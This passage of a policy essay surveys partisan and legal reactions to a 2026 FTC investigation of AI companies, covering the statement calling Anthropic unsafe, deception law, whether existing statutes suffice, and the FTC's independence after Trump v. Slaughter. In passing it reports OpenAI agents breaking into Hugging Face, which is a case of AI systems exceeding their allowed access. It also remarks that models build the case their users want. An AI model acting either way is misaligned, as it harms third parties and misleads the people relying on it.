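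The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes an unusually mixed group, from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Pinker has long been sceptical that AI threatens human survival, while Tegmark told Axios in July that people could already hear the "fire alarms". Both could sign because the statement accuses Anthropic of acting against its own warnings, an accusation people can accept without agreeing on whether those warnings are true.

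The statement does not appear to mention the FTC, and its timing has more to do with Anthropic's share offering. Its signers and Ferguson both distrust the company, but for nearly opposite reasons. Ferguson suspects AI companies of exaggerating the danger to win favourable rules, while the safety researchers among the signers think the danger is real and that Anthropic is making it worse.

The forum essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* made the same complaint before the statement was published. It argued that founding a "safety-first" competitor that then competed on capabilities had sped up the race so much that nothing else the company did could make up for it. The essay includes a warning that it is not a balanced analysis. Anthropic's argument that it has to lead to improve its rivals' practices is very hard to test, because nobody knows what the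 rest of the industry would have done without Anthropic.

Relations between the Center and Anthropic used to be better. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei and the co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah all signed the Center's 2023 statement on extinction risk. The organisers of the newer statement are therefore partly holding Anthropic's leaders to what they signed in 2023.

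An FTC lawyer might see a deception case in this, since Anthropic calls itself an AI safety company and more than a thousand people say it isn't a safe one, but the case would be difficult. A court could treat "safety company" as puffery because the term is vague, and Anthropic told investors openly in October that it was pursuing self-improving AI. Customers who thought Anthropic was careful might feel misled, but the FTC would still have to find a specific promise that the company made to customers and broke.

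## Political commentators on the right and left

In the political press, a conservative website welcomed the investigation most warmly, although leaders of the industry under investigation had lunched with Trump the day before. Raw Story, on the left, focused mostly on the awkward timing for the president. Democratic politicians appear to have said little. The sharpest criticism of Ferguson's approach to AI came in July from libertarians and civil liberties groups, who were objecting to a different FTC project.

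### Conservative support

Townhall, a conservative news and opinion site, had published *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* (Bolt, 2026) by 12:30 on the day of the disclosure. Bolt called the investigation "a major move toward accountability" and hoped it would be the first of many. Bolt wanted federal scrutiny to fall on the people who build and oversee AI systems, reasoning that a tool cannot intend anything. Ferguson had made the same argument in Austin a few days earlier.

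Bolt combined this support with some contempt for people who fear AI. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning the development of AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and Bolt complained that the proposal treats technical capability as evidence of sentience. But a ban on very capable AI doesn't have to assume that the AI is sentient. OpenAI's agents did not need to be conscious to break into Hugging Face, and a legislator can want to restrict a very capable machine because it is dangerous, as governments do with explosives.

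The article also quotes at length the senior FTC official who spoke to the New York Post. The official said that executives would have to testify about the dangers "they allege their products may have to consumers". The word "allege" might mean that the agency doubts the dangers are real, though a careful official would use it for any unproven danger. The official added that the Democrats want to "destroy this technology" and surrender to America's competitors. It was odd to attack the opposition while describing a consumer protection case, and doing so gave Democrats a reason to distrust an investigation many of them might otherwise have liked.

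Other reactions on the right were shorter. ZeroHedge, a financial blog with a populist following, tied the investigation to Ferguson's accusation that the companies want a regulatory moat. Neil Chilson, a free-market policy analyst and former FTC chief technologist, posted "Called it" on X. It isn't clear which prediction he meant or whether he approved of the investigation.

### Opinion before the disclosure

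Many conservatives already distrusted the companies. On September 18, twelve days before the news broke, the columnist Erick Erickson accused them of regulatory capture in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He built the column around a reply to Amodei by David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel." Sacks also denied that METR was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." Some conservatives therefore already had a reason to welcome METR's inclusion in the investigation, though nothing public suggests the FTC was acting on Sacks's complaint.

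Erickson noticed that Amodei's essay asked for audits but did not mention product liability. Audits are a fixed cost, while liability grows with the harm a product does, so the largest companies would pay most of it. This helps explain how someone can oppose new AI rules and still want the government to pursue AI companies. The argument works less well for very large accidents. A startup whose agents did $1 billion of damage would go bankrupt and pay its victims only a small part of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than it would deter Anthropic.

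Erickson discloses at the end of the column that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of it after he asked it to synthesize the material. He seems to have enjoyed the irony of Claude describing a campaign for regulatory capture, but a language model will often build the case its user seems to want, so Claude's conclusion adds nothing to the evidence against Anthropic.

*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, had made a similar complaint about open models, which anyone can download and modify. It objected to Amodei's proposal to let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It argued that only rich companies could afford the tests, and that smaller developers' customers would end up with companies like Anthropic.

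Broadband Breakfast (2026) reported in August that Ferguson still considered competition among the makers of large language models healthy, pointing to almost weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He saw bigger risks in the supply of chips, power and construction. His view fits poorly with Erickson's description of Anthropic and OpenAI as the "two dominant firms", but the two can agree about the moat, since both worried about what Congress might do next.

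### Free-market doubts about the FTC's powers

No free-market writers appear to have called the investigation government overreach, though they had already objected to another of Ferguson's AI projects, a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The project began with an executive order from the president. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* recounts that the order called for the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. In its draft, the agency argued that AI companies have told the public, partly by implication, that their systems aim for the best possible output, so a company that secretly steered its chatbot's answers for ideological reasons would be deceiving its users.

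The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that this would give the FTC the power to decide which views are truthful and which are misleading. TechFreedom (2026), another free-market group, thought that most of what a chatbot writes is non-commercial speech, which the agency has never policed for accuracy. It noted that in 2004 a Republican FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation that often agrees with libertarians about free speech, had its own objections to the draft, including that companies could be liable for trying to comply with state nondiscrimination laws.

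These objections mostly don't apply to the investigation. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer is not expressing an opinion, and a company that promises to protect its users' data is making an ordinary commercial claim. The objections would apply if the FTC tried to prove that the companies exaggerated the dangers of AI, because the agency would then be judging whether a contested opinion about the future was sincere.

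Sayyed (2026), who ran the FTC's Office of Policy Planning during Trump's first term, made a narrower criticism that applies more directly to the investigation: under the agency's own deception policy, a representation "must be found, not assumed." To charge OpenAI with overstating its safety, the FTC would therefore need to find a claim that OpenAI made and show how consumers understood it. It could not start from what it supposes every AI company has implied.

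The closest thing to a free-market protest against the administration's treatment of Anthropic dates from June and concerns a different action from the FTC's investigation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, who called a directive against the company "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". Thierer also blamed Anthropic for inviting sweeping controls on frontier models. Someone with both views could easily object to the FTC's investigation and still feel little sympathy for Anthropic.

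### Raw Story and the Democrats

Raw Story, a left-leaning news site, published its article at 3:29 on the afternoon of the disclosure. *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) set the investigation beside Trump's remark, after he signed the White House accord, that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The headline makes the FTC sound furtive, though FTC investigations are normally secret. The article is calmer than its headline. It neither praises nor condemns the investigation, and notes that the case gives the administration "a useful talking point" against people who want a new legal framework for AI.

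That observation is probably the most perceptive in the partisan coverage. If the FTC can show that an old statute is enough to discipline OpenAI, Congress has less reason to write a new one. An administration that dislikes AI regulation can therefore have a reason to investigate AI companies. This doesn't prove that Ferguson opened the case for that purpose, and companies that have to produce thousands of documents will face the same burden either way.

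House Democrats questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in August, and Senator Blumenthal wrote to Altman in September, before the FTC's interest became public. Yet no prominent Democrat appears to have welcomed or criticised the investigation. The midterm campaign was in its last weeks, which may fully explain their silence. Supporting the investigation would also have meant supporting Ferguson, whose independence Democratic senators had questioned in the spring, and opposing it would have looked like defending companies they were questioning themselves.

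Democrats won both chambers in November and will be able to issue subpoenas, not just write letters, from January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* is Hendrix and Jackson's running list of lawmakers' plans, and its latest entries concern the chipmaker Nvidia, which had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised an investigation of Nvidia and of the Commerce Department. Several Republicans also demanded answers, including Senator John Curtis of Utah, who asked which government officials had weighed in with Nvidia's board. Some members of both parties therefore want to scrutinize AI companies and their friends in government, but the new committee chairs will decide whether Ferguson has to explain his case to them.

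Consumer groups had also written to the FTC about AI before the disclosure. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed joint comments on the accuracy proposal on July 31. The privacy group EPIC (2026) used its comment to raise the voluntary safety commitments that seven technology companies made in 2023 and the OpenAI break-in, which was then days old. These filings indicate the groups' concerns over the summer, but they aren't responses to the investigation because it hadn't been announced yet.

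### Whether existing law is enough

The senior official argued that the country already has "plenty of laws in the books". Ferguson used to put this more cautiously. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) quoted him as saying that comprehensive regulation at the start of a possible technological revolution "would be foolish" and that "for now" the agency should enforce the laws it has. That wording leaves room for new rules later, once people know more about the technology.

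The argument has also had supporters on the left. *How Judges, Not Politicians, Could Dictate America's AI Rules*, an article carried by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes the institute's Sarah Myers West as saying that the more straightforward path was to "start with the existing laws on the books". She was recommending existing law as a first step toward an AI rulebook, however, while the official was recommending it as a substitute for one. The same article reports that another nonprofit, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI. It made the request in March 2023, more than three years before Ferguson's investigation became public.

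Supporters of new rules can fairly reply that Section 5 mostly works after the fact. The FTC can investigate a break-in and order a company to change its practices, but it has no general power to require tests before a developer releases a model. It would have to write a rule through a slow statutory process, or bring a case and obtain an order against one company at a time. Enforcement after the fact is not much use if the main worry is an accident too large for victims to be compensated.

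Sacks has mocked the alternative as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn replied in Fortune that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Erickson would presumably cite his own example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

The history of aviation supports both of them, because American airlines had two regulators. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. It protected established airlines so well that Congress began dismantling its system in 1978. Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies that aircraft are safe, and new airlines have entered the market under its rules ever since. Amodei's proposals for testing and audits resemble the FAA's work. His proposed limits on the speed of frontier development are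 closer to the board's, since they would influence how the leading companies compete. A conservative could consistently support the testing and audits while opposing the limits.

The administration's position is also somewhat in tension with itself, because it presents existing federal law as a modest alternative to new rules, but in the accuracy proposal it wants to use that law to displace rules that states have already passed. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that usually favours light regulation, doubted that this would work. It knew of no state AI law that prevented a company from also complying with the FTC Act, and it found the other main route to overriding state law even less promising.

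On the whole, existing law looks adequate for leaked images and poorly sealed tests, but much weaker against a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

### Whether the investigation contradicts the accord

Raw Story's contrast is somewhat persuasive as a comment on the administration's message, but Vice President JD Vance evidently saw no contradiction. Later on the day of the signing, he said that the companies "have to build products that are safe and good for American consumers", and suggested that the FTC and the Justice Department could step in if they fell short.

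In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, an essay published a week after the disclosure, the consultant Brinsa (2026) argues that voluntary safety statements can become evidence under consumer protection law. The essay's main example is Anthropic mistakenly telling Claude that it had no internet access, but no consumer read that instruction. The argument works better for documents that companies publish, such as the system cards that describe a new model's risks.

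The FTC already enforces voluntary promises under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. American companies can choose whether to promise certain protections for Europeans' personal data, and the FTC can sue those that break the promise for deception. A similar arrangement for AI safety would give the FTC some power to enforce the accord without a new statute, and it would give customers more reason to trust companies' promises.

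Critics of self-regulation would not find this very reassuring. A company that expects the FTC to enforce its promises has a reason to promise less, or to make its promises too vague to break. The companies also wrote much of the standard, so the FTC would be enforcing whatever they were willing to sign. In 2024 Samuel Levine, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, told the industry not to expect a repeat of the early 2000s, when the agency was content to let web companies regulate themselves. According to Axios' *FTC consumer chief fires warning on false AI claims* (2024), he said the agency was not "just closing our eyes" and hoping for the best. Levine served under President Biden, but Ferguson's supporters could say much the same about the present investigation.

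A more practical doubt is whether the administration will let the case go far. Gold (2026), in *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*, reported on October 8 that the agency still faced questions about how thoroughly it would investigate, given the administration's "light touch" on AI. The accord evidently did not stop the investigation, since Washenko (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, reported the first demands a week later. However, an agency can issue demands fairly easily, and a complaint against a company that had just signed a pledge with the president would be a better test.

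### Whether the FTC is independent of the president

For most of its history the FTC had some legal protection from the White House. Its statute allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. In March 2025 Trump nevertheless fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Their termination letters, quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, called their continued service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities" and did not accuse them of misconduct.

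Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the limit on removing FTC commissioners is unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so any official who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues people on behalf of the United States, all of which the Court regards as executive work. Trump can therefore dismiss Ferguson at any time and for any reason.

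Smith (2026), writing for the conservative Daily Signal, welcomed the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* and stressed that it applies to any president, not only to Trump. The best argument on this side is that an FTC investigation can cost a company millions of dollars and damage its reputation, so someone voters can remove ought to answer for it. A future Democratic president will have the same control over the agency, so conservatives are accepting a real risk.

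Liberals fear how Trump will use his expanded power to dismiss officials. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* predicted that the decision would help him seek "absolute control" over agencies that regulate banking, elections and communications. Some suspicion of Ferguson predates the decision. When Trump chose him as FTC chairman, Techdirt's *Incoming FTC Chair* (2024) described a leaked memo of his plans as a promise to launch openly political investigations. Liberals respond to the accountability argument by saying that most FTC investigations stay secret, so voters cannot judge them.

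No public evidence shows that Trump ordered this investigation. His formal control of the FTC doesn't establish that he did, and the case was awkward for him on the day after the accord. There is more evidence that Ferguson regards himself as part of the president's team. He said in September that Trump would set AI policy, he co-chairs the president's AI task force, and his agency drafted the accuracy proposal in response to an executive order. The senior official who described the investigation to the New York Post explained what "the president's interested in doing" alongside what the chairman wanted.

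The agency has also lost the people most likely to object in public. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* (2026) records that by a Senate hearing on April 15, only two of the five commissioner seats were filled, by Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. A third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, had left for a law enforcement post. Democrats at the hearing pressed the two men on their independence from Trump. A Democratic minority on the Commission could not have outvoted the chairman, but its members could have read the files and published dissents, as Ferguson did in the Rytr case. If the FTC now treated one AI company more harshly than another for political reasons, probably nobody at the top of the agency would tell the public.

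The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond by taking powers away from agencies like the FTC, or by requiring a minimum number of commissioners before they act. Trump would probably veto either change, and Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The Senate can also refuse to confirm new commissioners, but if it did only that, Ferguson and Meador would remain in charge of the investigation.

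Most of the worry about the FTC's independence is that a president will use the agency to punish a company. Anthropic has fought the administration in court, so it has an obvious reason to share this worry. The same power lets a president protect a company by telling the chairman to drop the case or settle it cheaply. This would be harder to detect, because the FTC can close an investigation without publishing its reasons, and the company that benefited would have no reason to complain.
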